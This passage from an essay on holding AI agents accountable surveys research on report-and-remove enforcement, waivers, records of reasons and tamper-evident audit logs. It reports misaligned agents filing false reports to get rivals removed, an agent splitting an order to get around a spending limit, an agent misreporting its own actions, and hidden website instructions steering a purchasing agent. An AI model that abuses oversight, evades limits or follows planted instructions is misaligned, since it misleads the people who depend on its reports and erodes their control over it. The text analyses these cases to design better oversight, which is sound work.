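Agents can also use enforcement to attack their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another in three simulated environments. In the first, marketing agents competed for the votes of simulated social media users, under norms against deceptive claims and similar conduct. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, agents fished a shared lake whose stock could collapse if they took too much.

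The simulations ran for up to 15 rounds, and half the agents were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of the misaligned agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They produced others by prompting a model to win at all costs, in some cases with a hint or an explicit instruction to misuse the reports. The only sanction was removal for the rest of the simulation.

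When every report led to removal, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones in the social media and chatbot environments. Agents trained on bad advice filed many false reports there, although nobody had told them to. One agent's stated reason was that a rival's post about a loudspeaker might be taking away its customers. In the fishery, agents with the same training mostly reported real offenders, presumably because overfishing by others left fewer fish for them.

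Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. Their score compares the share of violators removed with the share of compliant agents removed as a simulation proceeds, and random removal scores 1. The table gives results for agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. The last column gives each mechanism's lowest score across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

| Mechanism | Response to a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 |
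|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | Has a small language model check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | Also removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Weighs reports by the reporter's record before checking | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, with growing penalties for rejected reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

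Backfire did very well against agents whose prompts told them to misuse reports, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot environment. But it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as deliberate abuse, and the checker also makes mistakes. With the trained agents, it did worse than random removal in the chatbot environment.

RepVote and EscRepVote avoid this by giving each reporter a reputation:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

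Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker has accepted. Under RepVote, the penalty is f, the number rejected. Under EscRepVote, it is k × (1 + 2 + … + f), so each rejected report adds a larger penalty than the one before. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the checker examines the case when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough, but a report from an agent with a lower reputation needs further reports to reach the threshold.

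With k at its default value of 3, an agent with three accepted and two rejected reports has a reputation of 5/8, or about 0.63, under RepVote. Under EscRepVote, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 2) = 9, so the agent's reputation is 5/15, or about 0.33. To return to 2/3 without further rejections, the agent needs a total of four accepted reports under RepVote and eighteen under EscRepVote.

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, which makes it the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. But it has a weakness that 15 rounds may be too few to reveal. Ye and Steinhardt prove that, with escalating penalties, reputation falls towards zero for any agent that keeps filing a fixed share of false reports. They want this result because it stops an agent from hiding false reports among true ones, but it also applies to an honest agent that is wrong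 one time in ten. Such an agent would still have a reputation of 0.67 after 20 reports, but only 0.36 after 100.

Reputation thus substitutes for reasons. It takes little effort to track, and an agent cannot improve it just by giving a plausible explanation. But a reporter that keeps misreading ambiguous advertisements gets the same reputation as one that targets competitors if the checker rejects equally many of their reports. A platform could use reputation to decide which reports to check and still ask about reasons before imposing a serious penalty.

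None of the five mechanisms asks the accused agent for its reasons. The checker receives the norms, the accused's actions over the last three rounds and the reason the reporter gave, so only the reporter can argue its case. Every agent writes out its reasoning each round, and the model that labels violations for the final evaluation reads it. Ye and Steinhardt withhold it from the checker because a real platform would not have access to it. That is a fair assumption about private reasoning, but a platform could still ask the agent why it acted as it did.

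The omission could matter even in these simulations. Some bad agents sent their opponents misleading instructions to elicit weaker or norm-violating answers. An agent misled this way would have an excuse but no chance to give it. The problem would not show up in the scores either, because an agent that clearly broke a norm in any round counts as a violator, and removing it counts as a success whatever its reason for breaking the norm. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that milder penalties, such as temporary suspension or reduced visibility, would allow a more proportionate response when the evidence is ambiguous.

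### Who may grant a waiver

Granting a waiver requires what lawyers call a power, the ability to change what someone owes. Suppose a delivery robot must deliver a customer's parcel by noon and must not block the pavement. The customer can release the robot from the deadline because it owes that duty to her. She cannot permit it to block the pavement outside her house, because that norm protects everyone who walks there. If the robot blocks the pavement anyway, the city may waive the fine, but it normally cannot waive the claim of a pedestrian who fell over the robot.

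The effect of the decision also depends on whether it comes before or after the deadline. If the customer agrees at eleven o'clock to an evening delivery, the noon deadline no longer applies, and there is no breach to record. If she forgives the delay at one o'clock, the robot was still late, but she has waived her claim. A release beforehand lets the agent act without risking a penalty, but whoever grants it has to guess what will happen. Waiting until afterwards allows the decision to rest on evidence, though the agent has to act at its own or its operator's risk.

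An operator should not be able to waive its own fines. It is harder to decide how much discretion to give the person or program that applies sanctions. Yan and colleagues illustrate their programming language with an agent called Alice, who has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine, and another agent, Bob, has two seconds to apply it. If Bob does not, he faces removal from the system.

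This program's designer has in effect granted a waiver in advance for emergencies and given Bob no power to grant any other. If Alice failed because someone had given her false data, Bob would have to fine her or risk removal himself. A strict duty like his prevents favouritism and suits small, frequent fines. For larger penalties, Bob should be able to refer an unusual case to someone who can waive the fine. Slavkovik and colleagues leave such choices to the institution's enforcement policy.

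### When waivers become an unwritten rule

After an institution has waived the same penalty fifty times, operators will expect it to do so again. Slavkovik and colleagues cite the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who observes that people tend to infer what ought to happen from what usually happens. They come to feel entitled to what they are used to, although habit alone doesn't give them a right to it.

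Software can make a tolerated habit part of a product's design. Singh and Singh mention that Tesla announced an "assertive" driving mode in which a car may roll through a stop, although traffic laws generally require a complete halt. Police may overlook a rolling stop by one human driver on an empty road. If a manufacturer relies on that leniency, thousands of cars may do the same, and the police have never decided whether to allow it on that scale.

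An unwritten rule is also unfair to those who do not know about it. A new operator that programs its cars to stop completely will be slower than competitors that know what the police tolerate. If the police then start issuing fines without notice, the competitors can complain that they relied on the old practice. The police may end the practice, but they should announce the change first. The police will also find it hard to establish what the practice was, because an officer who looks away leaves no record. An institution that records its waivers avoids this difficulty.

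To decide whether a norm should change, an organisation needs to know why it waived penalties as well as how often. Suppose an online marketplace penalises sellers' programs for answering customers late, and in one year it waives 300 penalties, 280 of them because the marketplace's messaging system had failed. The marketplace should add an exception for these outages to the norm, because it can confirm them from its own logs and sellers cannot stage them to escape a penalty. The other 20 waivers each had a different reason, so the marketplace should keep deciding such cases individually.

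If the marketplace had instead waived the 280 penalties because its staff lacked the time to check sellers' claims about power cuts, the waivers would show a weakness in the checks, and a written exception for power cuts would invite more such claims. In the 2016 model, the Legislator does this review by comparing the norms with the history of sanction decisions and their outcomes. That history has to include the reasons for each decision, because the count of 280 waivers would be the same in both cases.

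### The institution's own reasons

An institution that demands reasons from others should record its own. In *Clay v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court reversed Muhammad Ali's conviction for refusing military service, because a draft appeal board had not said why it rejected his claim to be a conscientious objector. If the board had accepted the claim, Ali would have been released from the duty to serve before he breached it.

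According to the opinion on FindLaw, an applicant had to show that he opposed war in any form, that his objection was based on religious training and belief, and that it was sincere. The FBI interviewed some 35 people about Ali. A hearing officer, a retired judge, then found that Ali sincerely objected to all war on religious grounds and recommended granting his claim. The Department of Justice still advised the appeal board to deny it, in a letter suggesting that he failed all three tests. The board denied the claim without giving a reason. Ali refused induction, and a court convicted him.

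Before the Supreme Court, the government conceded that Ali's beliefs were religious and sincere, but it maintained that he did not oppose war in every form. The Court did not decide whether that was correct. The board had given no reasons, so nobody could know whether it had relied on this ground or on one of the two invalid ones, and the Court therefore overturned the conviction. Like the operator of the car that happened to avoid a falling ladder, the government had a reason that might have supported the decision but could not show that the board had acted on it.

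A federal appeals court went further the same year in *United States v. Stetter*. According to a later Supreme Court document on FindLaw, the rule required a draft board to state its reasons whenever it rejected a claim that appeared on its face to qualify for the exemption. These cases concerned compulsory military service and, in Ali's case, a criminal conviction, so they do not show that every small fine needs a written opinion. But the same problem arises elsewhere, because a reviewer cannot tell whether a decision rested on a bad ground if the institution never identified the ground.

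Institutions also need to give reasons when they grant a waiver, although the agent that receives one is unlikely to complain. An unexplained waiver may conceal a favour, and it is useless as a precedent because the next official cannot tell whether a new case resembles the old one.

Software can make such records with little effort. In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the enforcement program could add entries to its log but not change them, and the log linked each sanction to the rule, the evidence and the firm's change of status. Ye and Steinhardt's checker also writes a short explanation of each verdict, but the agents see only a list of removed agents. The operator of a removed agent would need that explanation to find out whether the checker had misread an advertisement or applied the wrong norm.

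## What a record of reasons must contain

An institution can record its own reasons whenever it makes a decision, but to learn an agent's reasons, it depends on what the agent or the software around it stored before anyone asked.

Suppose a food wholesaler runs a purchasing agent that may spend up to 5,000 euros per order without a manager's approval. One night, the agent orders a compressor for the cold store for 7,400 euros. The manager finds the invoice in the morning and wants to know why.

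Suppose an agent overspends on a replacement compressor and its supervisor reviews the purchase. An action log holds the time, supplier, item and price. From these she can work out that the agent exceeded its limit by 2,400 euros, but not whether it knew about the limit or looked for anything cheaper. A tamper-evident log adds cryptographic codes that expose later changes to the entries, so she can also check that nobody has edited the price. A record of reasons would also show that the old compressor had failed, that food worth 60,000 euros would have spoiled by seven o'clock, and that the agent had called her twice without an answer.

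| Later question | Action log | Tamper-evident log | Record of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the agent spend, and when? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if linked to the order |
| Has anyone edited the entry since? | No | Yes | Only with the same protection |
| Did the agent know about the limit? | No | No | Yes, by its own report |
| Did it consider a cheaper option? | No | No | Yes, by its own report |
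| Did it act on the reason it gave? | No | No | No |

The wholesaler can have both by storing the reasons in a tamper-evident log and linking each one to the order it explains.

### Six fields

A usable record for the compressor might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule known to apply | Orders above 5,000 euros need a manager's prior approval (purchasing policy, version 12) |
| Facts believed, and their source | Compressor stopped at 02:10 (its alarm). Food worth 60,000 euros will spoil by 07:00 (stock system, temperature readings). Manager did not answer at 02:14 or 02:22 (phone system) |
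| Options considered | Wait for the manager. Rent a refrigerated lorry (none before 09:00). Buy a compressor for 4,600 euros (delivery at noon). Buy this one (delivery at 05:30) |
| Reason for the choice | Only this option saves the food, and the food is worth far more than the extra 2,400 euros |
| Authority relied on | Standing permission up to 5,000 euros. None for the excess |
| Time | Reasons written at 02:30, order placed at 02:31 |

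In the procedure of Slavkovik and colleagues, these entries would supply evidence for the account and the argument in the case file.

The record should include the version of the rule the agent had loaded, because this separates disobedience from ignorance. If the agent had loaded version 11 of the policy, with a limit of 10,000 euros, it broke the rule unintentionally and the wholesaler should find out why the update failed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a control system store the policy clauses that produced each of its decisions. An auditor can then trace a contested decision to the clause responsible. That would explain why the system allowed the order, but not why the agent tried to place it.

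Each fact needs a source so that the manager can locate an error. If the stock system listed food that had left the building the day before, the agent reasoned well from bad data. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a format called the Agent Execution Record, which lists the text passages that entered the model's context rather than everything it could have looked up. The difference would matter if the agent had access to a list of deputy managers and never opened it.

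The options the agent considered show whether the breach was necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. In Vispute and Kadam's format, each rejected explanation of a fault is linked to the step that ruled it out. A purchasing agent could likewise link its note "none before 09:00" to the lorry firm's reply. If the record shows that the agent never considered calling a deputy, the manager has something to fix even if she accepts the purchase.

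The recorded reason must connect the facts to the agent's choice. "Placed to meet operational needs" would fit any order the agent places, so it doesn't explain why the agent placed a particular one.

It is easy to keep a poor record of who authorized an action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain emails before its agent sends them. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. Zhao concludes that the email broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete, because the confirmation shows only that the interface registered an event. For the compressor, an approval should name the supplier and the amount, since a manager who tapped "yes" when asked about replacing it may never have learned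 the price. The approval should be stored in a system that the agent cannot write to.

### From a trace to an account

Cranefield and Oren use the term "trace" for the information an agent keeps about a task. A trace contains the relevant state of the world at each decision point, which options the agent considered and which it took, with justifications, and the results it observed. It does not include what the agent uses for every task, such as its planning method or its library of plans.

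The trace covers more than the six fields because it continues after the choice. For the compressor, it would include the 05:40 delivery and the cold store's temperature at six. The manager needs those results to decide what to do next, but they cannot have been part of the agent's reason for ordering.

No fixed test determines what is relevant or when a trace is complete enough. The agent's designer may have thought that only prices mattered, while the manager mostly wants to know whom the agent tried to call. The trace could record the temperature once a minute or once an hour. A cheaper supplier might have opened at three, but it is unclear whether the agent should have kept checking. Cranefield and Oren suspect that no choice is provably correct and suggest that organisations may have to set the requirements as norms.

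A sensible norm would require the trace to include any item that could change how the institution responds to a breach. The failed phone calls could lead the institution to waive a sanction, but a temperature reading for every second of the night probably could not.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a result in *Auditable Agents* that supports working backwards in this way. If checking a policy requires a field that the record always omits, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains. For example, a log of a million orders with no field for approvals cannot show whether any large order was approved.

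A complete trace is not enough to serve as an account. If the agent sent the manager everything, including every sensor reading, search result and intermediate plan, she would have to find the answer herself. Cranefield and Oren point out that a human manager is highly unlikely to have the ability, resources and attention to analyse it all. They would have the agent choose a shorter, more abstract version that fits her question, and refine it as she asks for more. How to choose that version is an open research problem.

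An agent that chooses what goes into its summary can leave out anything that reflects badly on it. The manager should therefore be able to read the full trace behind the summary, much as an auditor can ask for the receipts behind a set of accounts.

### Reasons given at the time

Vispute and Kadam describe two runs of an agent that is diagnosing a database failure. In both, it checks whether a server is accepting connections and gets the same result. In one run it does this because it is working through the system layer by layer, and in the other because it recognised a code in the error message. They argue that nobody can reliably recover the reason afterwards, because the model may not have stated one, or may have made one up to fit what it had done. Their format therefore has the agent record, at every step, its intention, what it observed and what it concluded.

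An entry written at the time can still be false, as Vispute and Kadam concede, but the agent cannot fit it to later events. For example, the wholesaler's other compressor might fail at 04:00, before the manager first asks for a reason at 09:00. Without the entry from 02:30, the agent could then claim that it bought the new compressor as a spare.

The U.S. Supreme Court set a strict rule on this point for American administrative law in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing a holding company's plans to reorganise, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. Other shareholders could exchange their preferred shares for stock in the new company, but the SEC allowed the managers only what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest. It found no fraud, but it believed that earlier court decisions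 barred people in their position from such trading.

The U.S. Supreme Court read those decisions and found no such bar. The SEC then argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the order anyway, because managers largely control the timing of the process. That may have been a good reason, but the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order. The Court held that it must judge an order on the grounds on which "the record discloses that its action was based", and it sent the case back. It did not require the SEC to state its grounds in a particular form or with polish, only to disclose them.

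The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned the government's decision to end a programme that protected from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. The department gave its reasons in 2017, and nine months later a new secretary offered further reasons. The Court held that she could elaborate on the original reasons but could not add new ones without making a new decision.

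Only part of this carries over to software. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that American courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and may uphold a lower court's judgment even if that court gave the wrong reasons. Agencies are different under *Chenery* because Congress had entrusted the policy judgement to the SEC alone, so a court that supplied a better reason would be making the SEC's decision for it. But the wholesaler's manager may approve the purchase for a reason the agent never considered, because the agent's authority comes from the wholesaler.

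The rule also restrains a public body that is using its power against someone. A purchasing agent called to account is more like the person that power is used against, and people defending themselves can usually raise any defence they find.

A reason found later still cannot show how the agent decides, as with the car that happened to avoid a falling ladder. If the manager learns that the old compressor contained a coolant that becomes illegal next month, she may be glad of the purchase, but she has no better grounds for raising the agent's spending limit. She can record the coolant in her file as long as she marks it as a later discovery.

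Sending a case back for reconsideration is also less useful with software. After *Chenery*, the SEC reconsidered, gave a new rationale and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947. A purchasing agent can be run again on the same inputs, but that produces a second decision without showing the reasons for the first, and the compressor has already been installed by then.

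### Logs that expose tampering

A record's timestamp is useful only if nobody has changed the record since. An operator facing a large claim has a motive to rewrite the recorded reasons to look better, and in an ordinary database it could do so without leaving a trace.

The usual protection relies on hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from data. Any change to the data will almost certainly produce a different hash. In the prototype described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), each entry includes a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash. Suppose the compressor order is entry 42. If someone changes the price from 7,400 to 4,900 euros, the hash of entry 42 no longer matches its content. If they correct that hash, entry 43 no longer matches, because its hash was computed from the old one. A checking program recomputes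 every hash in order and reports the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the storage could still recompute every hash from entry 42 onwards. *AuditWeave* (2026), which presents a similar log, acknowledges this weakness and suggests publishing the latest hash to an independent timestamping service. A rewritten chain would then not match the published hash.

Nian and colleagues consider five properties necessary for an audit. The record must show what the agent did, cover the context, including retries and approvals, make it possible to decide whether the agent complied with policy, and identify who was responsible. The evidence must also be protected, and they rank protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. With a signature, outsiders can verify entries without relying on the system that produced them.

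They tested whether this was practical with Aegis, their own program, which intercepts each action before the agent performs it, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 interceptions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 1 per cent took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason not to keep such records.

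A system could have all five properties and still not record why the agent exceeded its limit. But a good record of context can provide a lot of evidence about motive. Suppose the wholesaler's software blocks the order for 7,400 euros, and a minute later the agent places two orders for 3,700 euros each with the same supplier. Even without a statement of reasons, that sequence is enough to suspect that the agent split the purchase to get around the limit.

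The manager could miss this pattern under some designs. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own hardware, and presents PunkGo, a program that keeps one. PunkGo deliberately does not record attempts that fall outside an agent's permissions, because the action never took place. Zhang notes that security systems usually log failed attempts to detect probing, and would let users add such logging. For accountability, it should probably be the default, since the attempt before a workaround can be the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

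PunkGo arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree instead of a chain. The program hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, represents the entire log. To prove that the compressor order is among 10,000 entries, the wholesaler has to supply only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. An outsider who has the root can check the proof without seeing the other orders. Recording an action took a median of up to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 actions a second. Producing a proof from 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds, but a test with 100,000 was impractical because the program reloads all the hashes after each new entry.

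PunkGo can also hold an action until a human approves it, and it logs both the request and the answer. A hold on orders above 5,000 euros would have given the compressor record a trustworthy entry for authority. But the food would have spoiled while the manager slept, unless someone else could approve the order.

The Action Provenance Graph proposed in *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) comes closest to a record of reasons. It links an agent's prompts, plans, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and outcomes, with a cryptographic signature on each significant step. If someone later questioned a diagnosis that an agent helped to make, a hospital could trace which patient records the agent used, what it concluded from them and which policies guided the result. But the paper only describes a plan for validation and reports no results. The planned measures include how often the system blocks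 malicious instructions and how reliably it can stop an agent. None of them tests whether the reasoning recorded in the graph actually produced the action.

### An unaltered record can be false

If the agent writes at 02:30 that no lorry is available, but it never checked, a hash chain will preserve the false entry unchanged. *AuditWeave* assumes honest recording and attests only to what was logged, not to whether it was true. PunkGo has the same limit, because agents act outside the program and then report what they did, and the program checks the format of the report but not its content. Zhang defends this as an explicit choice, arguing that proof of who claimed what, and when, is still useful.

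An intact log can still be incomplete. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers had introduced, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The chain could not have detected them because it only protects what the software writes.

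Zhao also proves a general form of the point about the two speeding taxis. If the same records fit one history in which a claim is true and another in which it is false, a procedure that reads only those records and never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable".

This also applies to recorded reasons. Suppose a second purchasing agent buys the same compressor because the supplier's website contained hidden instructions to prefer the supplier's products. If it fills in the six fields exactly as the first agent did, nobody can use the fields alone to tell the two agents apart. Zhao says that some things, including what a person understood or intended, cannot be determined even when every required record is present.

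Evidence recorded outside an agent's control can help check the agent's account of what it did. Vispute and Kadam propose three programs that independently record an agent's tool calls, shell commands and file changes where the agent cannot alter the logs. Another program compares these logs with the agent's own report and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. Vispute and Kadam mention an agent that reported searching the region "Montreal" when its request had specified "Ashburn".

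In the compressor case, the phone system could confirm the two calls, the intercepted requests would show whether the agent had contacted the lorry firm, and the software's configuration would show which version of the policy it had loaded. The agent's own account would be the only evidence of why it made its choice, but a false reason would be harder to invent because it would have to fit the other evidence.

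*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request write a receipt for it. The compressor supplier's system would then confirm the order independently of the wholesaler. But a lack of receipts doesn't show that an agent was idle, because it may have acted without involving a participating service. A supplier could also collude with the agent's operator to issue false receipts. Receipts cover only what the agent did, so at best they are indirect evidence for a stated reason.

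### What recording costs

Storage is the smallest problem. Using a stylised example rather than a measurement, Vispute and Kadam estimate that a record of a ten-step investigation takes 25 to 130 kilobytes, compared with about 560 for the snapshots that some agent software already saves. Even at the upper end, an agent that made 500 such decisions a day would fill only about 24 gigabytes a year. Retention deserves more attention, because a dispute over an invoice could easily start after the record has been deleted. By default, their software keeps 50 records and deletes them after 14 days unless someone marks them for keeping.

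Privacy is harder, because reasons tend to reveal more about people than actions do. The order for the compressor contains no personal information, but the reason for it might include that the manager did not answer because she was in hospital, which the agent had read in her calendar. Cranefield and Oren add that an agent may be working on several tasks for different people, so a trace for one person can expose another.

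A log that nobody can alter also conflicts with a person's right to have data erased. Zhang suggests encrypting entries with a separate key for each person and destroying the key when that person's data must be erased, though PunkGo does not yet do this. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries, so the chain can still be verified. Either way, the wholesaler could later prove that a reason had existed but could not read it. Nian and colleagues leave open which of these techniques can protect privacy and still preserve enough detail for an audit.

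Leaving the hospital out of the record entirely would be better. "Manager did not answer at 02:14 or 02:22" is enough to justify going ahead without her. Zhao similarly advises that independent logs hold only the fields needed to reach a verdict.

Cranefield and Oren observe that organisations often respond to a failure by adding a layer of bureaucracy for everyone. Academics, for example, have to document more and more for their universities' approval. Cranefield and Oren expect the same risk when software agents demand explanations. A program can write explanations much faster than a person can, but somebody still has to read them, and a manager who receives a page of reasons for every box of printer paper ordered will soon stop reading them.

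A good compromise is to keep a short automatic record of the policy version, the main facts and their sources for every order, and to require the options and the reason only when the agent detects a conflict with a rule. Software can fill in most of the short record without querying the model. Requiring reasons for detected conflicts is enough in the compressor case, because the agent detected that it was exceeding its limit. But an agent with an outdated policy would not detect that it was breaking a rule, so without the automatic record there would be no record of its decision.

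### How expecting to answer changes judgement

People who expect to answer for a decision may pay more attention to extraneous matters, become more cautious about change and take fewer risks, according to March and Olsen, whom Cranefield and Oren cite. Cranefield and Oren attribute these effects to human psychology and think rational software agents should be free of them unless designers build in human biases.

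Language models may also act defensively, because they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of defensive behaviour. Caution can also be rational. If a wholesaler investigates every order above a limit but never asks why food spoiled, an agent that wants to avoid sanctions should let food spoil rather than exceed the limit. The remedy is to ask for reasons when an agent stands by during a large loss, as well as when it breaks a rule.

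Lerner and Tetlock's review of psychological research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that expecting to be held accountable has no general benefit. People thought more carefully and self-critically mainly if they learned that they would have to justify themselves before they had formed an opinion. Those who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done. The best audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and how people reached their judgements. Its views also had to be unknown, because people tended to move towards views they knew the audience held. Sometimes the extra thought made judgements worse, because people gave weight to irrelevant details to seem thorough.

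Much of the earlier research favoured judging people on their process rather than their results. Chang and colleagues (2017) found mixed results in a ten-month forecasting tournament, where they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy predicted better than those held accountable for their reasoning, but accountability for reasoning did more to spread useful knowledge. Combining the two gave some of the benefits of each.

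A record of reasons mainly helps people judge the agent's process, since it preserves what the agent knew when it chose. The tournament suggests linking the record to results as well. Even if an agent gives an excellent reason for every emergency purchase, the wholesaler should worry if most of the emergencies turn out to be false alarms. The 1999 review also supports having the agent write its reasons before it places the order, and not telling it which reasons earn a waiver.

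All of this evidence is about people. Vispute and Kadam say that asking a language model for structured reasons often improves its answers, but they report no measurements. Their format would make a test possible, because it lets an operator rerun a past case with the original tool results and a different prompt. The wholesaler could tell its agent in half of the reruns that a manager will ask for its reasons, then compare how often the agent exceeds the limit in each half.

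## Getting an account when several agents acted together

A record of reasons can explain what one agent did. But when several agents share a task, the institution may not learn why the task failed, even if each agent keeps a complete and truthful record.

*Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2020) describes a cash machine run by two agents. A user agent deals with the customer, and a parser agent turns the text the customer types into a number. If a customer types "one hundred" instead of "100", the parser fails. When someone asks why, it can report only that it found a letter at index 0, the first position in the text. The report is true, but the parser has no information about where the text came from or what the number was for, so it cannot determine that the customer misunderstood the screen.

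The user agent does know this, but it needs the parser's report to learn that anything went wrong. It can then ask the customer to retype the amount. If many customers type words, it could bring in a third agent that converts words into numbers. An institution that questioned only the parser would probably have looked for a fault in the parser.

### Who owes an answer to whom

The institution first has to know whom to ask. Chopra and Singh's later paper, *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes that designers write this down as an accountability requirement, which specifies who is accountable to whom, for what expectation and under what condition. For example, a buyer is accountable to a seller for paying if the buyer has accepted the price and received the item. The organisation both parties belong to must also recognise the expectation as legitimate.

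Chopra and Singh apply this to an existing study of how a 501-bed hospital moved patients from its emergency department to its neurosciences ward. The ward's staff worried that patients arrived poorly cared for and often with incomplete laboratory work. The emergency department's charge nurse did not think this was the department's responsibility.

Tracing does not help much here. A log can show who moved the patient, but it has no entry for the laboratory work that nobody did. An accountability requirement identifies who should have done that work. Chopra and Singh make the emergency department accountable to the patient for completing it. Because overload is a legitimate reason for falling short, they also give employees the power to decline assignments beyond their capacity.

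In another case, the hospital's software did not notify nurses when a physician ordered a transfer, so they had to keep checking for orders. A program failed to send the notice, but tracing the requirement to send it leads to the IT operator, who is accountable to the hospital for making the program do so.

Chopra and Singh's work is theoretical, and they acknowledge that stating the requirements would not by itself prevent the problems. But it would let the hospital know in advance whom to ask for an account.

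### The right to ask and the ability to answer

The agent that owes an answer may not have the information needed to give it. *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides accountability into two dimensions. The normative dimension is one agent's right to ask and another's duty to answer. The structural dimension is the ability to answer, which requires control over the task and enough information about it, either first-hand or from other agents.

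They write an accountability agreement as AA(x, y, r, u). Once condition r holds, agent y may ask agent x for an account of task u, and x must give one. Agent x need not carry out u itself. Their example is a yoghurt production line:

(takeCup ∧ enableFiller) · fillCup · putLid

The symbol ∧ means that both events must happen, in either order, and the dot means that what precedes it must happen first. Different machines carry out the four steps, but a supervisor is accountable to a user agent for the whole process. The supervisor can give an account because each machine is accountable to it for its own step. The agreements form a tree, and every branch ends with an agent that is responsible for the step it reports on. Baldoni and colleagues prove that an account of any step can always reach the top of such a tree through a chain of agents.

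An account is a sequence of events relevant to the task. After each event, rules compute what remains to be done. Once takeCup and enableFiller have happened, fillCup · putLid remains. If the packager then puts a lid on the empty cup, the process can no longer be completed correctly, and the remainder becomes 0. The sequence takeCup, enableFiller, putLid is then an account of a perturbation, a disruption of the expected process.

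A designer can attach a recovery strategy to that account, such as throwing the cup away. The extended process ends acceptably if the line fills and closes the cup, or if the recovery follows the account. The tree ensures that the account can reach the agent in charge of recovery, which might not otherwise know that it had to act.

Baldoni and colleagues implemented the model in JaCaMo, a platform for programming agents together with their environment and organisation. When an agent entitled to an account asks for one, a norm obliges the other agent to provide it. When the account arrives, another norm obliges the recipient to start the recovery. The system blocks requests from agents without the right to ask, but an agent can still violate its obligation to provide an account.

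*Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for five robots that forge metal plates. When the supplier announces a delay, one robot requests the number of remaining plates from the feed belt. It slows production to 70 per cent of normal speed if five to ten remain, to 30 per cent if two to four remain, and otherwise stops. If the press slows down because a person has come near, the same robot requests the reason, receives a code and the person's coordinates, and stops the whole cell if the person is too close.

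The designer has to choose the possible reasons and responses in advance. Each request produces one account, not the open-ended exchange that Cranefield and Oren want. Suppose the press sends the code for "person nearby" and the safety officer wants to know why the press slowed down instead of stopping. The account does not contain the answer, and the model has no procedure for asking a follow-up question.

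The model also serves a different purpose from judging violations, since Baldoni and colleagues say that their account-givers are not rule violators. Their example is an agent that cannot deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road, and fining the agent would not clear the road. They also argue that sanctions can remove accountability, because an agent that has paid no longer has to explain itself. That is true of many parking fines, but an institution can demand both a payment and an explanation.

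### Questions that lead from one agent to the next

Agents need a protocol for follow-up questions, a set of rules about who may ask what and when the dialogue ends. Cranefield and Oren want it to allow "why" and "what if" questions, such as what a robot would have done under a different norm.

Existing protocols cover parts of this. In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021), a user questions a program about a plan it has made. The user opens with a set question, both sides may make only certain moves, and the dialogue can end when the user accepts the explanation or has nothing more to ask. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* has one language model question another about a moral decision. The questioner decides which of thirteen argument patterns the stated reason follows, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. It then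 adapts that pattern's critical questions to the case without adding facts.

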